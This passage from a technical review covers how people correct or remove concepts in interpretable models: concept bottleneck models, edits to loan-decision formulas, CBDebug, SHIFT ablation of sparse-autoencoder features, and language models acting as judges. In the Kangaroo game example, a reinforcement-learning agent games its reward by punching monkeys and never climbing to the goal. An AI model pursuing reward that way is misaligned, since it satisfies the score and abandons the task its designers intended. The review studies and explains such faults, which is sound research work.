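The benefit varied widely between tasks. Accuracy on keyboards rose from 52.0% to 78.7%, but accuracy on televisions, which had always appeared with fireplaces, rose only from 42.0% to 45.9%. Even the data-guided removal reached only 48.3% on televisions, so choosing better among the ten concepts would hardly have helped. The volunteers also worked with everyday objects, so they needed no expertise to know that a cat is not part of a keyboard. Yuksekgonul and colleagues do not report what the edits did to accuracy on new pictures of keyboards with cats, where some loss would be expected.

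*[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues, a 2024 attempt to reproduce the work, confirmed that the method largely preserves the original network's accuracy and does not need a dataset with concept labels. It did not confirm the claim that users can edit the whole model through its concepts, so the gains in the table need independent support.

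### Whether a weight belongs to the concept it names

A user who deletes the weight labelled "striped" changes the score by a known amount, but the label may be wrong. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept directions with random ones. On CIFAR-100, the model was only slightly more accurate with named concepts than with the same number of random directions. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the labels are right, because enough random directions preserve most of the information in the activations, and the final layer can learn to use it whatever the directions are called.

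Schmalwasser and colleagues then used artificial pictures of single objects whose true shape, colour and texture they knew. When they learned the concept directions from abstract patterns, the concept scores were 98% accurate on such patterns but 77% on the objects. The trained final layer still classified every object correctly, but accuracy fell to 21% when the researchers replaced that layer with the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes. The trained layer had learned to compensate for scores that did not reliably measure the concepts they were named after, so someone editing its weights by name would have been misled.

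They also offer a way to predict poor transfer without concept labels for the task. If a simple classifier can easily tell the pictures used to learn the concepts from the pictures in the task, the concepts will probably transfer badly. In their tests, this measure correlated with the actual errors at above 0.9.

In *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules* (2021), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues edited an image classifier without using readable terms. As Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe it, the method makes small changes to particular feature detectors inside the classifier, for example to make it treat a snowy road as a road. This needs no new final layer, but the changed detectors feed into later computations, so people have to test the model to find the effect on other pictures. With a GAM, they can read the effect from a formula.

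### Editing the factors behind a language model's decisions

*IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies readable weights to a language model's decisions from text, such as whether to approve a loan. The language model proposes yes-or-no factors, such as stable employment. It then rates the likelihood of approval for up to 256 combinations of these factors, in phrases such as "somewhat likely". The researchers fit a formula to these ratings, with a weight for each factor and each pair of factors. For a new application, the language model judges which factors hold, and the formula computes the probability of approval.

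One such formula has weights of 1.82 for stable employment, 1.67 for an acceptable debt ratio and a further 0.62 when both hold. To exclude employment, a person has to delete the 1.82 and every pair term that includes employment. An applicant with both advantages then gets 1.67 points from these terms, down from 4.11. Zero here means that a factor is absent, whereas in GAM Changer it means "average", so the edited formula scores every applicant as if they lacked stable employment. It will therefore approve fewer applicants unless someone also raises the constant.

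Deleting the factor's terms necessarily removes all of its influence on the formula. Written instructions are less reliable. When He and colleagues told language models to ignore a factor, its influence fell by 6% to 43%, depending on the model and the style of prompt.

They also tested whether experts could use such edits to correct mistakes. For 100 cases that IDEA had answered wrongly, 20 from each of five datasets, experts deleted factors they considered irrelevant and added any they thought were missing. These edits corrected 38 of the 100 answers. Equivalent feedback, given as written instructions to a language model that reasoned step by step, corrected 12.

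The model had answered all 100 test cases wrong, so the test could not show whether the edits also broke correct answers, and He and colleagues report no other check for this. Each decision also had only two possible outcomes, so any edit large enough to flip the answer counted as a correction, even if the expert's reason was unsound. A comparison with random edits, like the one in the pruning study, would have shown how many of the 38 corrections were due to expertise.

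The missing check could change the conclusion. With the largest language model tested, IDEA averaged 78.6% accuracy. Suppose a bank applied the experts' edits to 1,000 decisions made with that accuracy, so that 214 were wrong. Correcting 38% of the wrong decisions would gain 81 right answers, but the edits would cancel that gain if they also made just over 10% of the 786 right decisions wrong.

### When another term carries the same signal

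Separate terms in a formula may still depend on features that are correlated in the data. Suppose two features *x*₁ and *x*₂ are each +1 or −1 and always agree in training, and the score is *x*₁ + *x*₂. Deleting *x*₁ halves the score but never changes its sign on data where the two agree, so every answer on that data stays the same. Refitting the model without *x*₁ can then raise the weight of *x*₂ to 2, which restores the original score on that data.

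The image models of Yuksekgonul and colleagues contain terms like these. They trained one model to recognise handbags in photographs that usually also showed a person. Its five largest weights for "handbag" were on "bag", "platform", "woman", "person" and "toiletry". If a user deleted "person", "woman" would remain, and the rescaling step would increase its weight. The volunteers in the pruning study may have noticed such overlaps, since they removed an average of 3.65 concepts per task although each task had only one shortcut.

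Hospital records could have the same problem if they also listed, say, an inhaler prescription. When a user selects a group of patients, GAM Changer ranks the other features by how much their values in that group differ from those of all patients, so a likely substitute should appear near the top. The user still has to decide whether the substitute is also a fault or genuine evidence. In the loan study, the participant who expected the number of open accounts to reflect inexperience was counting on a substitute to keep useful information in the model.

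Other features can most easily take the place of a removed one when the model is refitted. In tests of IDEA, He and colleagues removed its factors one at a time and retrained the formula each time. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points, and at most 8.4, on a set of German credit decisions, and by an average of 1.4 points on commonsense questions. They attribute the small losses partly to correlated factors that made up for the missing one. This compensation helps when a factor is missing by accident, but it defeats the purpose when someone removed the factor to stop the model from using what it indicates. Most of the data scientists in the GAM Changer study said they normally fix a strange pattern by changing or dropping features, which usually means refitting the model. Editing the weights by hand avoids the compensation, but only until someone retrains the model on new records.

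In IDEA, an excluded factor can also regain influence without any refitting. When an application doesn't state a factor, the language model infers its value from the whole text, including the parts about the excluded factor. A poor credit history could therefore make the model less likely to assume stable employment, even after an expert has set the weight of credit history to zero. Testing for this would require changing the credit history in the application and rerunning the whole system.

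## Correcting and removing concepts in a concept bottleneck model

A concept bottleneck model in its original form learns its concepts from labelled examples, while a post-hoc bottleneck adds concepts to an already trained network. A person can correct the original form in two ways. They can intervene by replacing a concept's value in a single case, which leaves the model's rule unchanged, or they can remove a concept and retrain the model, which changes the rule for every later case.

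### From an X-ray to a grade

Koh and colleagues write the model as *ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*)). The first part, *g*, turns an input *x* into a list of concept scores, and the second part, *f*, computes the answer *ŷ* from those scores alone. In their medical test, the inputs were 36,369 knee X-rays, the concepts were ten signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and the answer was a grade of arthritis from 0 to 3. Each training example needs labels for its concepts as well as its answer, because training minimises two losses:

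Σᵢ [ (*ŷ*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)² + *λ* Σⱼ (*ĉ*ᵢⱼ − *c*ᵢⱼ)² ]

The first term measures how far the predicted grade for X-ray *i* is from the true grade *y*ᵢ. The second measures how far each concept score *ĉ*ᵢⱼ is from its label *c*ᵢⱼ, and *λ* sets the weight of this second term.

Suppose that a model has three concepts and a linear final layer. One X-ray shows a narrowed joint, no spur and no calcification, and its true grade is 1. A radiologist sees that what the model scored as a spur is a flaw in the image, and sets that score to 0:

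| Concept | Weight | Model's score | Points | Points after the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone spur | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Narrowed joint | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Calcification | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Predicted grade** | | | **1.8** | **0.9** |

Before the intervention, the squared error is 0.64 for the grade and 0.89 for the three concepts together. With *λ* = 1, the concept error makes up more than half of the loss. With *λ* = 0.01, it adds only 0.009, so the loss barely penalizes inaccurate concept scores.

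Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training. A joint model learns both parts at once with the loss above. A sequential model learns the concepts first and then trains *f* on the resulting scores. An independent model trains *f* on the true concept labels, so *f* doesn't receive predicted scores until the model is in use. On the X-rays, all three were about as accurate as an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, the joint model misclassified 19.9% and the other two about 24%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

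### Correcting one case

To test interventions, Koh and colleagues simulated a person who always knows the true value of a concept. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Most of the true values came from a single radiologist, so a radiologist and a model might do better together than either would alone. Koh and colleagues say that showing this would require studies with people. On the birds, they corrected related concepts together, such as everything about wing colour. Accuracy rose substantially only after they had corrected several of these groups, partly because they chose the groups in random order.

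The benefit also depended on the training method. When the simulated person corrected all ten X-ray concepts, the independent model had the lowest error, although it had done slightly worse than the others without help. Its final part had learned from true concept values, the same kind of input the person supplies. The final parts of the other two models had learned from predicted scores, so true values were unfamiliar input. Corrections also helped less when the final part was a linear layer than when it was a small neural network, although the two had been similarly accurate beforehand, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

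None of these corrections changes the model itself. If the next X-ray has the same flaw, the model will again score the flaw as a bone spur, and the radiologist will have to correct the score again.

### Scores that carry more than their concept

An intervention can also make a correct answer wrong. The usual explanation is leakage, in which concept scores contain information about more than the concepts they are named after. Suppose training with a very small *λ* has turned the "bone spur" score into a general measure of severity, which the final layer multiplies by 3. An X-ray with a real spur and a true grade of 1 gets a score of 0.33, so the predicted grade is about 1, which is correct. A radiologist who sees the spur sets the score to 1, and the predicted grade rises to 3.

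Koh and colleagues observed a mild effect of this kind. In a joint model trained on the X-rays with *λ* = 0.01, replacing the concept scores with the true values slightly increased the error. They attribute this to the scores matching the true concepts less well. The result shows that a correct intervention can make predictions worse, but it does not prove leakage, since distorted scores could have the same effect without leakage.

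Independent training offers some protection, because the final part isn't trained on the model's own scores and so can't learn to use any extra information in them. He, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Chat-CBM*, trained the two parts separately for this reason. Independent training may also lower accuracy, since some of the joint model's four-point advantage on the birds could have come from leaked information.

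Leakage is a particular worry when conditions change. If several concept scores carry information about the background, correcting the wing colour removes that information from only one of them. Koh and colleagues tested their models on changed backgrounds, but without interventions. Each bird species appeared against its own kind of background in training, and they shuffled the backgrounds for the test. An ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test pictures, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept appears on many backgrounds in training, and the background predicts the concept less well than the species.

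Still, about 7% of the concept scores were wrong, compared with 3% on ordinary bird photographs, or roughly eight wrong concepts per picture instead of three or four. A person would therefore have more to correct in new conditions, and corrections may also work differently there. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) say that how much interventions help depends partly on whether the corrected values resemble the training data.

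### Information that bypasses the concepts

A list of concepts seldom contains everything a task needs, so designers often add a side channel that passes other information from the input straight to the final part of the model. The unreadable second layer in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' post-hoc models is one example. Side channels raise accuracy but weaken interventions. If a side channel in the X-ray model also responded to the flaw in the image and added 0.6 to the grade, setting the spur score to 0 would leave that 0.6 in place.

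Debot and Marra measure how much a model depends on its side channel. They replace the side channel's contents with something that does not vary with the input, and count how many answers stay the same. If 600 of 1,000 do, the model scores 60%. (They put the 95% margin of error in this example at two percentage points, but the inequality they cite gives about four.) They can also add a penalty during training for any difference between the answers with and without the side channel.

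Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even when the task was to add two handwritten digits and the concepts were the digits themselves, which contained all the necessary information. One cause is a final layer that is too simple. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two expresses that rule, so a model with a linear final layer has to work out the combination in its side channel. On the digit task, such models trained with the penalty were either accurate but wholly dependent on the side channel, or independent of it but very inaccurate. Models with a neural network as the final part could be both accurate and independent, but people cannot read that network's rule.

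The penalty barely reduced accuracy on photographs of celebrities. The most accurate linear model scored 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. In the layer that predicted whether a person was young, the large weights moved from unnamed features to concepts such as grey hair. Models trained with the penalty also responded more to interventions. However, Debot and Marra warn that a model can respond well to interventions even when its side channel carries a lot of relevant information, so good results from corrected concepts don't show that the side channel is harmless.

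### When the concept is not the one the person means

A concept score can be free of leakage and still measure the wrong thing. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as a description together with the set of things that fit it. On this view, a model's "black wings" concept matches a person's concept only if both apply to the same birds. Nobody can check that for every possible picture, since even a grid of 10 × 10 black or white pixels allows about 10³⁰ patterns. Developers check a sample of labelled pictures instead, and Koh and colleagues point out that if the sample is skewed, a model can score well on the concepts by using shortcuts.

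The original bird labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels by majority vote. If most of the crows in the data had black wings, the labels said that all of them did. A model could then score well on "black wings" by recognising crows. A person who corrected that score for an unusual crow would be describing the colour of its wings, while the model's score would reflect its species.

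In *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020) let the user decide what each concept includes. They worked with medical records, in which each diagnosis or prescription has its own code. A concept is a list of codes and applies to any patient whose record contains at least one of them. The user starts the concept "anxiety" with a single code, such as generalised anxiety. The program then finds the codes that would most improve its predictions and proposes the one the user seems most likely to accept, based on earlier answers. The user might accept a drug for anxiety but reject insomnia, even if including insomnia would make the predictions more accurate.

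They tested the method on 9,802 patients with depression, predicting who would receive an antipsychotic drug within a year of a first antidepressant. After ten proposals per concept, the learned concepts agreed with the intended ones in 77.8% of cases, compared with 64.8% for the better of two other interactive methods. Prediction accuracy was 60.6%, close to that of the other two methods but below the 67.0% of a model without readable concepts.

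The user in these tests was a program that accepted every code on a prepared list and rejected all others. No wrong code could enter a concept, so all remaining errors came from missing codes. Lage and Doshi-Velez do not establish how accurately real users would answer. A clinician might accept a code that seems to fit but makes the concept worse.

Sometimes the concept a person needs is missing from the model. *Chat-CBM* replaces the final layer with a language model that reads the predicted concepts as words and chooses among likely answers. In one example, it mistook a crested auklet for a rhinoceros auklet, then changed its answer when the user mentioned a forward-curving feather on the head, which was not among the model's concepts. Users can also tell it to ignore a concept, though such instructions were unreliable in the tests of IDEA.

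### Removing a concept and retraining

Correcting a concept case by case wastes effort if the concept should never affect a prediction. But deleting its weights, as the volunteers did in the pruning study, can leave substitutes in place, and ordinary retraining can strengthen them because the shortcut still helps the model fit the training data. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) retrained a bird classifier after removing its background concepts, and "water" and "bamboo" appeared among its most important concepts. In a classifier of cats and dogs, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase".

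Their method, CBDebug, therefore uses the person's choices to change the training data:

1. A person looks through the model's concepts and marks the unwanted ones, such as "beach" and "forest".
2. The model scores every training picture on the marked concepts. These scores serve as estimated labels for the shortcut.
3. The program gives more weight to pictures in which the shortcut and the class disagree.
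4. It alters some of the other pictures by mixing in images of unwanted concepts, without changing their class labels.
5. It retrains the model on the weighted and altered pictures.

In the third step, the program copies the data and randomly shuffles the class labels in the copy, which breaks any link between birds and backgrounds. It then trains a small classifier to tell real combinations of scores and labels from shuffled ones. If the classifier gives a picture's combination a probability *η* of being shuffled, the picture's weight is *η*/(1 − *η*). The 1,000 invented photographs from the opening section include 475 waterbirds over water and 25 over land. After shuffling, there would be about 250 of each. The weights are therefore 250/475, or about 0.53, for a waterbird over water and 250/25 = 10 for one over land, so each combination counts as much as 250 photographs.

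Estimated background labels give a weaker correction than exact ones. The Waterbirds training set has 1,057 waterbirds over water and 56 over land. With one user's choices, the weights averaged 0.6 for waterbirds over water and 7.1 for those over land, whereas exact labels would have given about 0.27 and 14.7. The user's weights raised the effective share of waterbirds that appear over land from 5% to about 39%, but completely removing the link between bird type and background would have required 74%, the share of land backgrounds in the whole set.

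The fourth step is meant to weaken the link further. The program is more likely to alter pictures with lower weights, for example by blending bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird over water. This resembles the altered copies in CAIPI, except that the person marks a concept once instead of a region in every picture. It could also help with perfect confounding, where reweighting fails because there are no photographs of waterbirds over land to give more weight to.

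Enouen and Galhotra asked six computer-science graduate students to mark unwanted concepts in two kinds of model. PIP-Net learns its own concepts and displays them as typical image patches, while a post-hoc bottleneck uses concepts named in words. The tasks were Waterbirds and telling cats from dogs. In the second task, the shortcut was whether the scene was indoors or outdoors. The table gives worst-group accuracy, including results for ProtoPDebug, an earlier method that penalises a model for responding to unwanted patches.

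| Correction | Patches, birds | Patches, cats and dogs | Words, birds | Words, cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Removal only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6% | 52.4% | – | – |
| CBDebug without altered pictures | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

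Removal alone helped the patch models a little and made the word models much worse. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the word models had too few good concepts left. Those models used only about 10 to 30 concepts, while the patch models used 100 to 200. CBDebug gave the best result in three of the four columns. Reweighting alone did best in the third column, but results there varied so much between sessions (a standard deviation of about 16 points) that its advantage means little. Average accuracy rose in all four cases.

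In a test on hair colour, however, CBDebug lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7% while raising worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%. A language model, GPT-3.5, marked the unwanted concepts. Afterwards, the five most important concepts for dark hair were "dark color", "granite", "mirror", "eyebrow" and "house". At least three of these have nothing to do with hair, so the new model probably relied on shortcuts too.

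The human feedback may also have contributed less than the table suggests. Enouen and Galhotra compared CBDebug with a method that needs no feedback and infers the shortcut from how training proceeds. On the patch models, that method reached 75.4% for birds and 56.0% for cats and dogs, so the students' choices added little more than a percentage point on the second task. The students mostly agreed about patches, but their average agreement about concepts named in words was 51% on birds and 45% on cats and dogs. CBDebug also treats a marked concept as unwanted for every class, so a user can't tell it to ignore "water" for birds but not for boats.

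### Pruning a concept from a game-playing agent

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) removed concepts from agents that learn video games by trial and error, with points as the reward. Each agent first lists the objects on the screen and their properties. Fixed formulas then compute relations between objects, such as distance and speed, and a decision tree uses these values to choose a move. The agents played at least as well as ordinary neural networks on all nine games tested.

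In Pong, each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The decision tree showed that the agent placed its paddle mainly according to the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation above 0.99. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may have made the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

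To check whether their agent was using the opponent's paddle as a stand-in for the ball, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The agent's score fell to the level of random play, and so did the scores of ordinary networks trained on the normal game. Heat maps of those networks had looked sensible, highlighting the ball and both paddles. A heat map can show that the opponent's paddle matters, but not that the agent is using it in place of the ball.

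The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects. The resulting agent played well whether or not the opponent was visible. Removing it was enough because the best substitute for the opponent's paddle was the ball, which is the feature the agent should use. In the bird pictures, the best substitute for one background concept was often another background concept.

Removing the opponent's position took away some legitimate information, because a player can use it to aim. The agent compensated by hitting steep shots that are hard to reach. The design also allows a narrower edit that removes only the distance between the two paddles and keeps the opponent's position available for other purposes. These results come from favourable conditions, since the researchers acted as the experts and took nearly perfect object positions from the game's memory.

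Delfosse and colleagues also found a fault in another game, Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey. Punching monkeys on the ground floor earns more points than climbing, so the reward encourages an agent to stay there. Pruning alone would not have fixed this. They pruned the concepts they considered unimportant for the game and added a reward for getting closer to the joey. With both changes, the agent completed the level.

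## Deleting features found inside a language model

Ordinary language models lack the readable parts that are designed into concept bottleneck models. Their activations are long lists of numbers, and a single position in a list, called a neuron, often responds to several unrelated things. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) shows one neuron that responds to the beginnings and ends of sentences, capital letters and numbers. A person could look for concept directions instead, but only for concepts they had thought of in advance. Deleting an unexpected feature requires a tool that can find features without a list of concepts.

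### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of many, then rebuilds the activations from those features. Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards. At each point in that model, the activations for one word form a vector **x** of 512 numbers. Each autoencoder has 32,768 features and approximates **x** as

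**x̂** = **b** + *f*₁**v**₁ + *f*₂**v**₂ + … + *f*ₙ**v**ₙ

Here **b** is a constant, **v**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, with length 1, and *f*ᵢ is how active the feature is on this word. Training on about 2 billion words and word fragments of general text minimises

‖**x** − **x̂**‖ + *λ* Σᵢ |*f*ᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, which pushes most of the *f*ᵢ to zero. Suppose *λ* is 0.1, the value Marks and colleagues used, and the autoencoder can rebuild one vector in two ways. If it uses one feature with an activation of 3, the error is 0.5 and the loss is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. If it uses 40 features with activations of 0.2 each, the error is only 0.1, but the loss is 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9. Training therefore favours the single feature. The trained autoencoders for the outputs of the model's six layers had an average of 54 to 108 features active at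 once.

This loss does not reward features for being readable, so people have to check whether they are. They look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly, with the relevant words highlighted, and at the words whose predicted probability changes most when the feature is switched off. One of the Pythia features responds to female-related words in biographies of women and makes "husband" and "née" more likely as the next word. Another responds to "nurse" and "RN".

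Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers from an online group to rate how interpretable such units were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The features that mattered most in the biography task described below averaged 81.5, compared with 52.8 for random features and 36.0 for the neurons that mattered most. The raters often described a feature by topic and overlooked grammar, so they might write "text about politics" for a feature that responded to plural nouns.

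### SHIFT, step by step

Marks and colleagues used these features to correct a classifier built on a language model. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. The program estimates how much each feature contributes to the classifier's decisions and lists the ones with the largest effects.
2. A person reads each feature on the list and judges whether it is relevant to the task.
3. The program ablates the irrelevant features, which means setting their activations to zero whenever the model runs.
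4. Optionally, the researchers retrain the classifier on the original data.

The exact way to do the first step would be to switch off one feature, rerun the model and see how much the classifier's error changes. But the autoencoders covered 16 points in the model and had more than 500,000 features between them, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients. If *m* is the error on one text and *f* is the feature's activation, then

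change in *m* ≈ −*f* · ∂*m*/∂*f*

Switching off a feature with an activation of 3 and a gradient of −0.2 should raise the error by about 0.6. Because the gradient can change as the activation falls, the researchers averaged it over ten points between the current activation and zero. They then added up each feature's effects over all the words in a text, averaged the totals over texts, and kept the features whose average was above a threshold.

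Ablating feature *i* subtracts *f*ᵢ**v**ᵢ from the activations and leaves everything else unchanged, including the part the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. This part, which nobody can read and SHIFT doesn't edit, accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations.

### Professors, nurses and gender

The experiment used short professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The classifier averaged Pythia's activations over the words of a biography and applied a linear layer to the result. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

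The first step produced a list of 67 features. Many responded to gendered pronouns or names, and a few to words about nursing or passages about science and academia. The researchers read all 67 and judged 55 irrelevant. They used general web text to interpret the features, but no labelled biographies beyond the training set.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Match with gender | Worst group |
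|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Limited to 20 named concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 features ablated by human choice | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

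The middle column gives the share of answers that gender alone would have predicted, so a classifier that ignored gender would score about 50%. The second row shows a concept bottleneck that compares each biography with 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". None of the keywords refers to gender, yet 60.1% of the bottleneck's answers matched gender, which suggests that some information about gender leaked through.

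Ablation raised accuracy on male nurses and female professors from 24.5% to 84.5%, and lowered it on male professors and female nurses from 99.3% to 92.5%. These figures can be calculated from the table's first two columns because each group is half the test set. Profession and gender point to the same answer for male professors and female nurses, so accuracy on that half is the sum of the two columns minus 50 points. They point to opposite answers for male nurses and female professors, so every answer matches exactly one of them, and accuracy on that half is the first column minus the second plus 50 points. The classifier trained on balanced data scored 92.4% on male professors and female nurses, so the loss there is about what would be expected when a classifier stops using gender.

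Retraining then improved both halves, to 91.1% and 95.1%, even though the retraining data still contained only male professors and female nurses. When Enouen and Galhotra removed background concepts from a bird classifier and retrained it in the ordinary way, other background concepts took their place. In this case, retraining changed only the final linear layer, and the features that gave it information about gender stayed off. Apparently too little usable information about gender remained for the layer to rely on it again.

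The test was easier than many real tasks because a person can see that "she" has nothing to do with being a nurse and that "RN" does. In a task with dozens of professions, a feature for words about childcare might be both good evidence that someone is a nanny and a stand-in for gender. Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a method for people who don't know the shortcut in advance, but they judged the features themselves, in a test they had built around gender. They also didn't compare their results with ablating a random 55 of the 67 features, though a random comparison was informative in the pruning study by Yuksekgonul and colleagues.

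### Did people choose better than the data?

For the fifth row of the table, a program used the balanced biographies to rank the 67 features by how much they contributed to predicting gender, then ablated the top 55. A person using SHIFT does not have this balanced data. The program's and the human's choices of features gave the same accuracy on profession, but worst-group accuracy was 13 points higher with the human's choice. Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT matched this comparison and don't discuss the gap.

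One possible reason is that the program had to choose 55 features. Any two sets of 55 features drawn from the same 67 share at least 43, so the difference in results comes from at most 12 features in each set. After choosing the features that clearly tracked gender, the program had to add others that had little effect on gender, and some of those may have carried information about profession. A person who sees that a feature responds to "nurse" and "RN" keeps it, whatever its measured effect. If the program ablated that feature, the classifier would miss more nurses and perhaps get more professors right, so average accuracy could stay the same while accuracy on the worst group fell.

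However, the published figures are inconsistent. By the arithmetic above, male nurses and female professors averaged 84.2% after the program's choice. Even if one group had scored 100%, the other would have scored 68.4%, so the published 62.9% can't come from the same test with equal groups. After the human choice, the better of these two groups scored 93%. If that group had scored the same after the program's choice, the worst group would have scored about 75%, and the human advantage would almost disappear. The result is good evidence that people can match a choice made with balanced data, but only weak evidence that they can beat it.

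### Features the autoencoder misses

A person can judge only the features that an autoencoder has learned, and autoencoders tend to miss rare concepts. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tried to fill these gaps one subject at a time. They searched a large text collection for passages similar to five biographies, collected 8 million words and word fragments, and trained the existing Pythia autoencoders further on this text. They also tested a severe case of missing features by cutting each autoencoder from 32,768 features to 4,096.

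| Autoencoders | Worst group after ablation | Match with gender | Worst group after retraining | Match with gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 54.0% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 53.4% | 89.5% | 51.9% |
| Cut to an eighth | 48.6% | 68.2% | 57.1% | 68.8% |
| Cut, then specialised | 78.8% | 52.2% | 88.5% | 52.1% |

In the third row, the autoencoder lacks the features a person would want to delete. The classifier still relied on gender after the ablation, and retraining did not help. This supports the explanation above for why retraining worked in the original experiment. Retraining on confounded data can restore accuracy once enough of the shortcut is gone, but if much of it remains, the retrained layer uses it again. Specialised training repaired most of the damage even after the cut.

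The advantage of the specialised autoencoders over the ordinary ones is less certain. Muhamed and colleagues ranked the features using balanced data instead of human judgement, tried ablating between 1 and 200, and kept the number that gave the best accuracy on held-out labelled biographies. Yet their three figures for the ordinary autoencoders are identical to those that Marks and colleagues reported for features chosen by people, so the comparison may mix two ways of choosing features. The worst-group accuracy of 88.5% is also slightly too high to be consistent with the 90.2% accuracy on profession in the same row of their results, which would allow 86.8% at most. After retraining, the two kinds of autoencoder were only half a point apart.

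### A language model as the judge

A person can read 67 features in an afternoon at most, but larger models produce longer lists. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), for example, describes a search for background features among 4,096 components in CLIP. That was too many to inspect by hand, so a language model, GPT-5-mini, rated each component from 1 to 5 for how strongly it related to backgrounds or locations, and the program switched off every component that scored 3 or more.

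*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) automated SHIFT in a similar way. Its program ranks features by how far each one's direction moves the classifier's score, multiplied by how much more active the feature is in one class than in the other. For each of the top features, the program shows Claude 3.5 Sonnet the five texts that activate it most and the five words it makes most likely. Claude then rates from 0 to 4 how closely the feature relates to gender and to each profession. The program ablates the features that Claude judges unrelated to the task.

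The judge's ratings agreed only moderately with people's. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, even after Karvonen and colleagues had revised the instructions using 60 examples they had labelled by hand. The judge often gave a rating of 0 to features that were related to a concept, so the researchers counted any rating of 1 or more as related.

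They also tried leaving out the judge and ablating the features that contributed most to a separate gender classifier. This takes seconds, and it ranked autoencoders in much the same order as the version with a judge (a correlation of 0.81). But it needs gender labels, so someone must already know about the shortcut, whereas SHIFT was attractive because a person might discover the shortcut by reading the features.

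In another experiment, Karvonen and colleagues ablated gender features at different points in Pythia-70M. Accuracy on professors and nurses was 59% without ablation and 88% with autoencoders throughout the model. A newer type of autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features, reached 90% from a single layer. Editing only the embedding, the vector that represents each word before the model uses any context, gave 86%, so much of the correction consists of making the model ignore particular words, such as "she". Deleting those words from the biographies might work nearly as well and needs no autoencoder, but Marks and colleagues did not compare SHIFT with that method.

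### Larger models

Karvonen and colleagues also ran the automated test on Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion adjustable numbers. The table gives accuracy before and after the best ablation they found with any autoencoder.

| Model and professions | Profession | Match with gender |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor or nurse | 72% → 91% | 77% → 52% |
| Pythia-70M, architect or journalist | 63% → 88% | 86% → 53% |
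| Gemma-2-2B, professor or nurse | 86% → 65% | 64% → 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect or journalist | 80% → 55% | 69% → 94% |

For the Gemma rows, the researchers ablated the profession features instead of the gender features. Classifiers built on Gemma relied mainly on profession, even though gender predicted the labels just as well, so removing profession gave them a more substantial effect to measure. They then measured how much better the classifier became at predicting gender. This tests whether an autoencoder separates the two concepts, but it doesn't correct a fault. The classifier's remaining reliance on gender also depended on the training settings. When Karvonen and colleagues trained it on large batches of examples, fewer than 55% of its answers matched gender, and they chose smaller batches to get a more even mixture. Anyone planning to apply SHIFT to a larger model should therefore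 first check whether the classifier has the fault, and whether changing the training settings would remove it.

*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for comparing autoencoders, includes a version of this procedure without the judge. According to *SAEBench*, checks by people and by a language model found that the automatically chosen features matched the intended concepts. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

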